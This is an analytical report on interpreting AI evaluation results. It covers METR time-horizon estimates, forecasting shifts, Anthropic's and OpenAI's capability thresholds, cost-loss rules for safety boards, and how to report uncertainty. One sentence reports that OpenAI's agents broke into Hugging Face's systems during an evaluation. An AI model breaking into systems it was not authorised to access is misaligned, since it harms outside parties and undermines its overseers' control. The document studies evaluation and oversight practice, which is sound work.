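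The November headline, that the "intelligence explosion" would happen in 2027 "after all", concerns a different milestone. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. Comparing this with Kokotajlo's January median for AGI would suggest a shift of more than three years. But his August median for the superhuman researcher was the end of 2028, so that forecast moved by between one and two years.

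The condition attached to the forecasts had also changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) specified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this, although some of the forecasters had already assumed it. Part of the difference between January and November may therefore come from the changed condition.

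The November shift was based on many sources of evidence, the biggest of which was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

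Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. This suggests that the model was wrong, the estimate was too high, or both. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed the model. When they kept only simulations that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

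In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when the companies were already describing rapid progress. A forecaster can react too little to the early evidence and then too much to the report that confirms it.

### A jump on METR's chart

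METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Many readers looked only at the point estimate on METR's chart and treated the increase over the previous record as precise.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, objected in a note for METR. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but Kwa still saw little point in caring whether a model was just below the previous best or 10% or 20% above it.

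Even a large lead between two models can shrink when the tasks change, as happened when METR replaced its tasks in January 2026. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.1 times that of GPT-5, which came out three and a half months earlier. METR's trend for models since 2023 predicted a factor of 1.6 over that period, so progress seemed to be speeding up. On the new tasks, the factor was 1.5 and the trend predicted 1.8, which suggested a slight slowdown. Because the same two models supported both readings, neither deserves much confidence.

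The next record, a horizon of about 14.5 hours that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, caused more alarm. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the result had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". Six days after that report, METR corrected the figure to about 12 hours. That was still twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but the lower end of the interval was 5 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy, we really mean it".

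The first figure was still being cited after it was corrected. Two weeks after the correction, Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, introduced the chart with METR's February announcement of more than 14 hours. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, from autumn 2026, states that an AI could do 17 hours of human work in April but gives no interval. It does mention the 50% success rate and that METR could no longer measure such long horizons accurately.

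### What the hours mean

Many readers also misunderstand the unit. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and METR's Sydney Von Arx told the magazine that people were reading too much into it. When the magazine returned to the problem in November, it blamed the complexity of METR's measures, according to Newsroom America.

The hours in a five-hour horizon are the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the time a model can work alone. The model usually finishes much faster. Such a horizon also doesn't mean that a company can safely hand over every shorter task. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a model can automate. In visual computer tasks, such as operating a program by looking at the screen,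 METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software.

Even careful journalism can easily lose these distinctions. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint from the New York Times, correctly warns that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace. But it also describes the horizon as the length of task that an agent can complete "reliably", which overstates a 50% success rate.

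In May 2026, a new METR figure for Claude Mythos caused another scare. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR had used a 50% success threshold, that the tasks covered only software, and that Mythos was close to the trend on Epoch AI's index. Checking a surprising result against a second measure is good practice, because the second may not share the first one's faults. But the trend itself was steep, so none of these points shows that progress was slow.

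### When only the estimate moved

METR's new tasks also changed the estimated pace of progress. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, said the most relevant news was that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster". That was accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI progress had sped up in January.

METR had already estimated growth of about 10 times a year for models since 2024 using its old tasks, and it estimated 17 times using the new ones. Both estimates were based on largely the same models, and changing the tasks didn't make those models improve any faster.

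People who forecast from the chart still had good reason to revise their forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the figure to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because of the new tasks and partly because new models had continued the fast trend. A corrected measurement can show that progress was already faster than forecasters thought, which brings their predicted dates forward even if progress hasn't sped up.

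Reporting can also hide a change in the estimate. Newsroom America wrote in its summary of the November article that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper gave about seven months. Someone who read only the summary would think the estimated pace had not changed since 2025.

METR's study of programmers led to the opposite confusion, because in that case the AI tools really had changed. According to The Star, a randomised trial in 2025 found that developers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. Sceptics treated this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. In early 2026, a follow-up by METR suggested that the tools were probably now speeding developers up by about 20%.

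Developers were using newer tools in the follow-up, so its result doesn't show that the first was wrong, only that the 2025 figure was a poor guide to 2026. The change from a 19% slowdown to a 20% speed-up also doesn't measure how much the tools improved. As Lifland and colleagues explain in their August update, METR thought the follow-up understated the benefit because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

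### Did GPT-5 show a stall?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators took it as a sign that progress had stalled, but METR considered the model's time horizon to be on trend.

METR's figures support that view. On the tasks METR used at the time, GPT-5's horizon was 1.47 times that of o3, which OpenAI had released 113 days earlier. The original rate of one doubling every 207 days would have given 1.46 times. On the January 2026 tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 1.77 times that of o3, and the trend since 2023 would have given 1.82 times.

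The name GPT-5 probably led people to expect a larger leap. On the January tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about 61 times that of the first GPT-4, having doubled roughly every five months. But OpenAI had released several models stronger than GPT-4 in between, including o1 and o3, so anyone already using o3 saw only the last small part of the gain. More frequent releases make each step look smaller even when the pace is steady.

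GPT-5's result could not rule out a stall. Its 95% interval on the old tasks ran from 68 to 281 minutes, which includes both o3's 94 minutes and the 193 minutes expected from the faster trend since 2024. The evidence against a stall became much stronger as later models came out, and Epoch AI eventually found clear acceleration since 2024 on several measures, mostly in programming and mathematics.

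A result can also be on trend and still justify a later forecast. In the month of GPT-5's release, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* scenario had assumed faster progress than the old trend, so a model that only kept up with that trend was mild evidence against the scenario. Moving a forecast later for this reason is very different from believing that progress has stopped.

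METR's November tests of judgement can be misread in the same way. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which looks like no progress. But METR also graded the designs against a quality bar, and those grades improved. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

### What the misreadings changed

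The clearest documented effects are on forecasts and how forecasters present them. After the January articles, the AI Futures Project changed its website to show Kokotajlo's dates by default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. In November, the project cited METR's Anthropic report as the largest single reason for its new dates.

In July, they had already proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The November evidence made their call for a pause or slowdown in AI development more urgent but was not its origin.

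The evidence for effects on governments and companies is much weaker. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. This shows that the scenario reached the White House, but not that it changed a policy. According to The Star, chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars hoping to keep METR's curve rising. The article names no executive or company that made such a decision because of the chart. Companies also had other reasons to invest. By February 2026, nine months after its release, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

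A misreading of METR's Anthropic report could have more direct consequences. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point and invited METR to examine the claim.

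METR's best guess is that the pace has doubled, which is exactly the threshold, but its range runs from 1.3 to 3. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. But if only the speed-up due to AI counts, the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7 is slightly too low. Readers who look only at the best guess will think the matter is settled, while those who wait for proof may assume that Anthropic has not crossed the threshold when it quite possibly has.

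## When should a change lead to action?

A safety board can make a mistake by waiting for proof or by acting too soon. To decide whether to act, it needs the probability that a change is material and an estimate of how bad each mistake would be.

### The cost of acting and the loss from waiting

In the 500-question example, the board had decided that a rise of 5 points in a hazardous skill would be material. Suppose stronger safeguards cost $1 million, and a material rise without them would cause $10 million of harm on average. (These sums are invented.) If C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting prevents, the possible outcomes are:

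| | Rise is material | Rise is not material |
|---|---|---|
| Board acts | C | C |
| Board waits | L | 0 |

Acting costs C either way. Waiting costs L with probability p, or p × L on average, so acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than C:

act if p > C / L

Under what meteorologists call the cost-loss rule, the students in the snow experiments should have advised closing the schools whenever the chance of heavy snow was above one in three. Closing carried a 2-point penalty, and staying open in heavy snow carried a 6-point penalty.

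In this example C/L is 0.1, so the board should act if the chance of a material rise exceeds 10%. Two of the priors described earlier lead to opposite decisions, even though the result and the costs are the same. A board that treats every size of change as equally likely puts the chance at 15% and expects to lose $1.5 million by waiting, so it should act. A sceptical board, which knows that such updates seldom change the score much, puts the chance at 0.7% and expects to lose only $70,000 by waiting, so it should wait.

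Even the sceptical board should act if the possible harm exceeded about $140 million. But its decision would then depend on a very small probability, which varies greatly with the assumed shape of the prior.

By the same rule, a board that declines to act at 15% is behaving as if the loss were less than seven times the cost of the safeguards. If its members think the loss would be far greater, they should reconsider.

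Few safeguards prevent the whole loss. If a safeguard prevents a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises to C / (e × L). Suppose extra logging costs $50,000 and prevents 30% of the loss, while delaying the release costs $2 million and prevents 90%. Taken separately, the logging is worthwhile if the chance of a material rise is above 1.7%, and the delay is worthwhile if it is above 22%. If the chance is 15%, the board should add the logging and release the model on time.

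### Why statistical significance is the wrong trigger

The 3-point rise is not statistically significant. A board that acts only on significant results would keep the old safeguards, even if it put the chance of a material rise at 15% and expected to lose more by waiting than by acting.

A statistically significant result can also lead to needless action. On a test of 20,000 questions with the same churn, a 1-point rise is more than three standard errors from zero, but there is practically no chance that the true rise exceeds 5 points. A significance test measures how surprising a result would be if nothing had changed. It doesn't measure how large a change must be to matter, or how harmful a mistake would be.

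This trigger also rewards weak testing, because a developer that wants to avoid new safeguards can run a smaller test. A rise has to reach 3.8 points to be significant with 500 questions, but 8.5 points with 100.

### Putting the burden of proof on safety

Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. For a hazardous skill with a margin of 5 points, such a test starts from the assumption that the true rise is at least 5 points, and the developer has to produce evidence against it. Usually, the whole 95% interval for the rise must lie below the margin.

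In the running example, the interval runs from −0.8 to +6.8 points, so the new version fails. This means the developer hasn't yet shown that it is safe, not that it is dangerous. The developer would need about 1,800 questions to pass with the same 3-point rise. This is a much better incentive, because the developer now benefits from running larger tests.

The test also produces more false alarms. With 500 questions, a version passes only if its observed rise is below about 1.2 points, and 27% of unchanged versions would fail by chance. For a board with no preference about the size of the change, a pass means the chance of a material rise is below 2.5%, so the test is equivalent to the cost-loss rule with C/L at 0.025. A board whose ratio is 0.1 could instead use an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance above its upper end. Here the upper end is 5.5 points, so the new version still fails.

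A non-inferiority test depends on a sound evaluation, because a harness that stops both versions from succeeding will make them look equally safe. Small rises can also accumulate. Five successive updates that each add 2 points could all pass the test but add 10 points together. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the one for which it chose the safeguards, not just with the previous one.

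The same burden of proof can apply to arguments that rest on more than a single score. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR didn't need to show that the risk was high to make this objection. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, and because people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them.

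### Retests and safety margins

The board that puts the chance at 15% could pay for a second paired test, on 500 new questions, before acting. Averaging the two results would reduce the standard error from 1.9 to 1.4 points. The board can calculate in advance that it would still act with a probability of 43%, and would wrongly decide to wait with a probability of 1.7%:

expected cost with a retest = 0.43 × $1 million + 0.017 × $10 million = $0.6 million

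Acting at once costs $1 million, so the retest is worth up to about $400,000. The sceptical board expects to lose only $70,000 by waiting, so no retest could be worth more than that to it.

A retest also takes time. If a tenth of the harm would occur before the result arrived, the delay would cost the first board about $130,000 on average. Temporary safeguards could prevent some of that loss.

The board should decide beforehand how to combine the results. If it keeps retesting until one result looks harmless, it will eventually get one. Requiring both results to be significant is also risky, because it lowers the chance of detecting a true 5-point rise from 73% with one test to 54%.

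A safety margin is a simpler precaution. The board acts when the observed rise passes some figure below 5 points, to allow for bad luck in the test. With C/L at 0.1 and no preference about the size of the change, the right figure is 2.5 points, because that result leaves a 10% chance that the true rise exceeds 5. The table compares this trigger with three others:

| Board acts when the observed rise exceeds | Chance of acting on an unchanged version | Chance of missing a true 5-point rise |
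|---|---|---|
| 5 points (no margin) | 0.5% | 50% |
| 3.8 points (statistical significance) | 2.5% | 27% |
| 2.5 points (cost-loss rule) | 10% | 10% |
| 1.2 points (non-inferiority) | 27% | 2.5% |

Raising the trigger always reduces false alarms but misses more real changes, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both mistakes, the board needs more questions, or questions that distinguish the versions better.

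### Separate thresholds for imposing and lifting

Suppose a model's true rise is 2.5 points, and the board tests it every month on 500 new questions. If the board used 2.5 points as the trigger for both imposing and lifting safeguards, each result would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the board would change course about six times a year. If it lifted safeguards only when the observed rise fell below zero, it would change course about twice a year.

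The drawback is that false alarms last longer. If the model hadn't really changed, the safeguards would usually stay on for one month under the single trigger, but for two months on average under the lower threshold.

The cost-loss rule itself supports a lower threshold for lifting safeguards than for imposing them. If $600,000 of the $1 million goes on setting them up, keeping them costs only $400,000, and the ratio of cost to loss falls from 0.1 to 0.04. The board should therefore impose the safeguards when the chance of a material rise is above 10% and lift them only when it is below 4%.

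### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a Critical threshold for computer security. A model meets this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

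On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluation results and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all agentic use of the model.

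A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on showing safety, as a non-inferiority test does. OpenAI didn't publish a probability or an estimate of the consequences, so outsiders can't check whether its threshold for acting was sensible. The evidence was still "preliminary" on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the first model to meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this test, Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments,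 it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

A single working attack proves that a model can carry it out, whatever its average score, so the small number of questions matters less here than when comparing two percentages. But the threshold refers to "many" systems, and the published expert assessments cover one browser and one operating system. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's judgement for the rest.

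The delay caused by acting on a changed result is also hard to isolate. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It attributes that pause to a separate incident, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. A larger run restarted on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, not because a later test had found the models less capable. Tying the restart to safeguards prevents a noisy score from starting and stopping the training.

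Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly interrupt legitimate users' work, including work unrelated to security. But in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to the strongest capabilities because refusals alone would still let some attackers through.

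### What Anthropic's policy measures

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to assess because it concerns a rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which no current model seems close to doing. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, either observed or expected by Anthropic. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

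METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 is close to the second quantity, but it applies to well-specified tasks and compares the present with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy compares the present with both the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it achieved without such help. If that fastest progress was 20% faster than METR's average, the 1.9-fold growth METR found in Anthropic's capability index falls to about 1.6. This is a real possibility because Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came from causes other than AI.

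The policy doesn't require AI alone to double the pace. Zvi quotes METR's view that AI is probably responsible for a majority of the present acceleration. If AI accounts for 60% of the increase in a doubled pace, its own contribution is a factor of 1.6, so an estimate such as the AI Futures Project's 1.7 is compatible with meeting the threshold.

Doubling the pace is also very different from doubling each researcher's output. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, based on the company's claim that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

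Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why overall progress speeds up much less than the researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

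0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If computing power and labour matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much labour. Under the same assumption, doubling labour makes algorithmic progress only 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's lower limit of 2 is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic has met its threshold.

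Cotra suggests that doubling the pace of progress now requires researchers to work about ten times as fast, because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because METR found such self-reports hard to interpret and Cotra's figure could easily be wrong by a large factor.

The shape of the trend is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) informally reanalyzed METR's chart and found that a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the index well. On that reading, the continuing pace is less than double the earlier one. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts such indexes altogether, but uses hardly any Anthropic data.

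### Who says Anthropic crossed the threshold?

The public statements changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration below twofold |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly crossed by mid-July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Appears already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
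| 10 November | Anthropic's second amended prospectus | Met, based on expected progress |

In between, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Zvi reports. The August figure was already close to the threshold of 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the private version of the risk report, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been met by July. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

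Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted report. The statements from 9 and 10 November are compatible because the first concerns one model, while the second concerns future models and Anthropic's overall rate of progress. Anthropic has therefore stated publicly that it has met its threshold, but not that it has observed a sustained doubling caused by AI.

Outsiders can't check the basis for that decision, because Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report, including forecasts for future models. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public dependent on the judgement of METR and of a company with a large financial interest in the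 answer.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. Its policy calls for closer monitoring, better protection against theft, the use of AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems, and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

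METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, and treats the threshold as an early warning. If METR's best guess of 2 is also its median, and the baselines are comparable, there is about a 50% chance that the pace has at least doubled. The cost-loss rule then justifies any precaution that costs less than half the loss it would prevent.

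### Early action and frequent reversals

The main argument for acting early is that a change shows up late in the results. In dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index now rises about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15. A month after such a change, the index would be only 1.2 points above its old path, within the uncertainty of many single-model estimates on Epoch AI's similar index. By the time the gap is clear, researchers will have been working at the faster pace for months. If safeguards also take months to build, a board that waits for confirmation will have them much too late.

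Acting early leads to many false alarms. If a board acts whenever the chance of a material change is at least 10%, nine in ten cases exactly at that threshold will not have needed action. This is the expected result of the rule when the loss is ten times the cost, but critics may count each unnecessary action as a blunder. If the board records the probability, cost and loss when it decides, others can judge the decision fairly.

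Frequent reversals are harder to justify. Each one adds the expense of removing and rebuilding safeguards, interrupts users' work, and may teach staff to ignore the next warning. Attackers can also exploit any period without protection. A board should therefore start with measures that are easy to impose, such as logging and restricted access, and lift them only when it has strong evidence that they are unnecessary. But permanently restricting a harmless model also has drawbacks, particularly when it stops defenders from finding and fixing flaws.

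Conditions for lifting a measure are most useful if outsiders can verify them. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the company decided on the delay before it declared its threshold met. The delay may still have been worthwhile, but an outside evaluator would need to see the training schedule and the security requirements to confirm that the delay happened and that Anthropic did the work before resuming training.

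## How should a change be reported?

Whether or not a safety board acts on a changed result, it has to explain its decision to people who never saw the data. They need to know how large the change is, how uncertain that estimate is, and whether the board's view of the risk has changed. Statisticians, intelligence analysts and AI evaluators have written guidance on parts of this, but none of it covers the whole task.

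### Official statistics

The most detailed advice on reporting change is the Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018), written for the producers of Britain's official figures. It advises them to report the direction and size of every change, the uncertainty of the change itself, and the longer trend. They should also explain any new definitions or methods, and put important warnings next to the relevant figures, not in a footnote. Phrases such as "exercise caution" are not enough, because they don't tell readers what they can and can't do with the numbers.

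One of the guidance's examples of good practice is a headline that puts drink-driving deaths in 2016 at between 220 and 250, with a central estimate of 230. Because the range is in the headline, a journalist who copies only that sentence also copies the range.

The guidance is weaker on changes that aren't statistically significant. Another of its examples describes a fall in road deaths from 1,799 to 1,710 in a year as not significant and probably due to natural variation. If deaths occur independently, the standard error of the difference is √(1,799 + 1,710), or 59, and the 95% interval runs from 205 fewer deaths to 27 more. Natural variation could explain the fall, but so could a real improvement of more than 10%. The guidance also suggests the phrase "broadly stable" when the latest change is not significant. In the 500-question example, readers would probably take that phrase to rule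 out a 5-point rise, although the interval includes one.

The Government Statistical Service distinguishes planned revisions from corrections of mistakes, and wants statisticians to explain the scale, cause and impact of both. Departments should publish a policy on which figures they expect to revise and when. They should also measure how much first estimates usually change, so that readers know how much to rely on new ones.

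Sport England's correction of its exercise survey is a good short example. Its software had classed people who did exactly 150 minutes of activity as "fairly active" instead of "active". The organisation explained the fault and said that it had slightly undercounted active people but that the overall patterns were the same.

### Intelligence analysis

American intelligence analysts have to report changes in their judgements as well as in their data. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires them to state whether each major judgement agrees with earlier published analysis, departs from it or is the first on its topic. They must also explain how new information or different reasoning led to the judgement. The explanation can be short but must avoid boilerplate.

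The distinction between new information and different reasoning is useful in AI evaluations. A board may raise its estimate of a risk because a new model scored higher, or because a statistician found a mistake in the analysis of an old model. Only the new model's higher score is evidence that models have improved since the last report.

ODNI also wants analysts to name developments that would change their minds and point out significant disagreements between agencies. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used terms for confidence without explaining them. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty.

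The exemption that lets analysts mention only changed judgements in recurrent reports, such as daily ones, is a poor fit for AI. If an evaluator publishes a new score every month without commenting on the risk, readers can't tell whether the evaluator reconsidered the old judgement or forgot about it. A sentence confirming the judgement would show that the evaluator had reconsidered it.

### AI evaluations

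*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, the international network of AI evaluation bodies, recommends that evaluators publish the purpose of a test, the method, the model's version and settings, the main limitations and any conflicts of interest. If a language model graded the answers, they should give its version and prompt. Almost all results should have confidence intervals.

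The network also lists what to withhold, such as dangerous questions and successful methods of tricking a model. Withholding these seldom stops an evaluator from reporting a change well. For example, an evaluator can publish that the new version gained 55 correct answers and lost 40 without revealing the questions.

The AAIMES Network's advice treats each evaluation on its own. An evaluator could follow it fully in two successive reports, and readers could still have to search both reports to find out whether the prompt or grader had changed. Even then, they couldn't calculate the paired interval for the difference between the results.

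The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, deals with change more directly. Key Updates now supplement the full editions because the field moves too fast for a yearly report. The first update (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) gives several pairs of scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 2,500 expert-level questions, models released in early 2024 scored under 5%, and the best model in August 2025 scored about 26%. The longest 50% time horizon rose from 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year.

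The update's text gives no intervals for these figures. This hardly matters for the exam, which has so many questions that the standard error of a 26% score is less than 1 percentage point. It matters more for the time horizon, because the upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5, the leading model that August, was about four times the lower end. The update acknowledges that evaluations have "known shortcomings" and cites an analysis whose title puts the share of wrong answers in the exam's chemistry and biology sections at about 30%. That figure should appear next to the score, because a faulty answer key limits how high any later score can go.

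Bengio and colleagues' update describes in useful detail some judgements that developers changed. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold, though it had not established this. But the update does not list which of the review's own judgements had changed since January. A second update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covers safeguards and risk management.

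The next full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), has a narrower scope, focusing on risks from the most capable AI. If a risk in the first edition is missing from the second, the reason may be the new scope rather than a lower estimate of the danger. Readers comparing the two editions need to know about the change in scope, and the foreword discloses it.

| What readers of successive results need | Government Statistical Service | ODNI | AAIMES Network | First Key Update |
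|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Required | Not covered | Not covered | Given |
| Interval for the change | Required | Not covered | For single scores only | Missing |
| Chance of a material change | Not covered | Likelihoods in general | Not covered | Missing |
| Smallest change the test could detect | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Missing |
| Other things that changed | Required | Partly covered | Current set-up only | Partly given |
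| Whether the judgement moved, and why | Not covered | Required | Not covered | No list |

An evaluator could cover most of what a change report needs by combining the statisticians' rules for numbers with the intelligence analysts' rule for judgements. The report would still lack the chance of a material change and the smallest detectable change, and a safety board needs both to decide whether to act.

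### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many experts fear that readers will take an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. The fear is reasonable, because inconsistent forecasts reduced trust in Burgeno and Joslyn's snow experiments. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested it, with a total of 5,780 people.

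In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number. Others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence explaining that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated the number and the people who had produced it:

| Average rating | Number only | Number and range | Number and words |
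|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number (out of 7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers (out of 7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain but didn't significantly reduce trust in it or in the writers. The vague sentence reduced trust in both, perhaps because readers had to imagine how wrong the number might be.

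The third experiment is closest to an evaluation report because it concerned a change. About 1,200 people read one of eight versions of a statement that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding the word "estimated" did not make the figure seem less certain. The Government Statistical Service recommends words like this to signal uncertainty, but evidently they aren't enough on their own. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did make the figure seem less certain, and it reduced trust in the number by only 0.10 points, which could be chance.

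Giving the same range as "±99,000" reduced trust by about half a point. This evidence is too weak to justify avoiding the ± sign altogether, because the estimate for the written range was too imprecise to rule out a similar fall, and the ± sign caused no significant loss of trust in the fourth experiment.

That experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the European Union, and a national sample of about 1,050 people. Participants who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall but reacted to the stated uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else.

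Across the four online experiments, a numerical range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by a negligible 0.03. The verbal statement reduced trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes a growing body of research in which openness about uncertainty does not undermine credibility.

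The fifth experiment used a real article on the BBC News website, which reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. 1,531 readers answered questions about it. Some saw the new figure with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who did considered the figure slightly less certain than other readers did, but the range had no detectable effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

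The BBC article reported a rise in unemployment but gave a range only for the new level. Because that range included the old figure of 3.8%, a careful reader might have suspected that nothing had changed, but couldn't have used it to work out the interval for the rise. Evaluators make the same mistake when they report an interval for each model's score but not for the difference between the scores.

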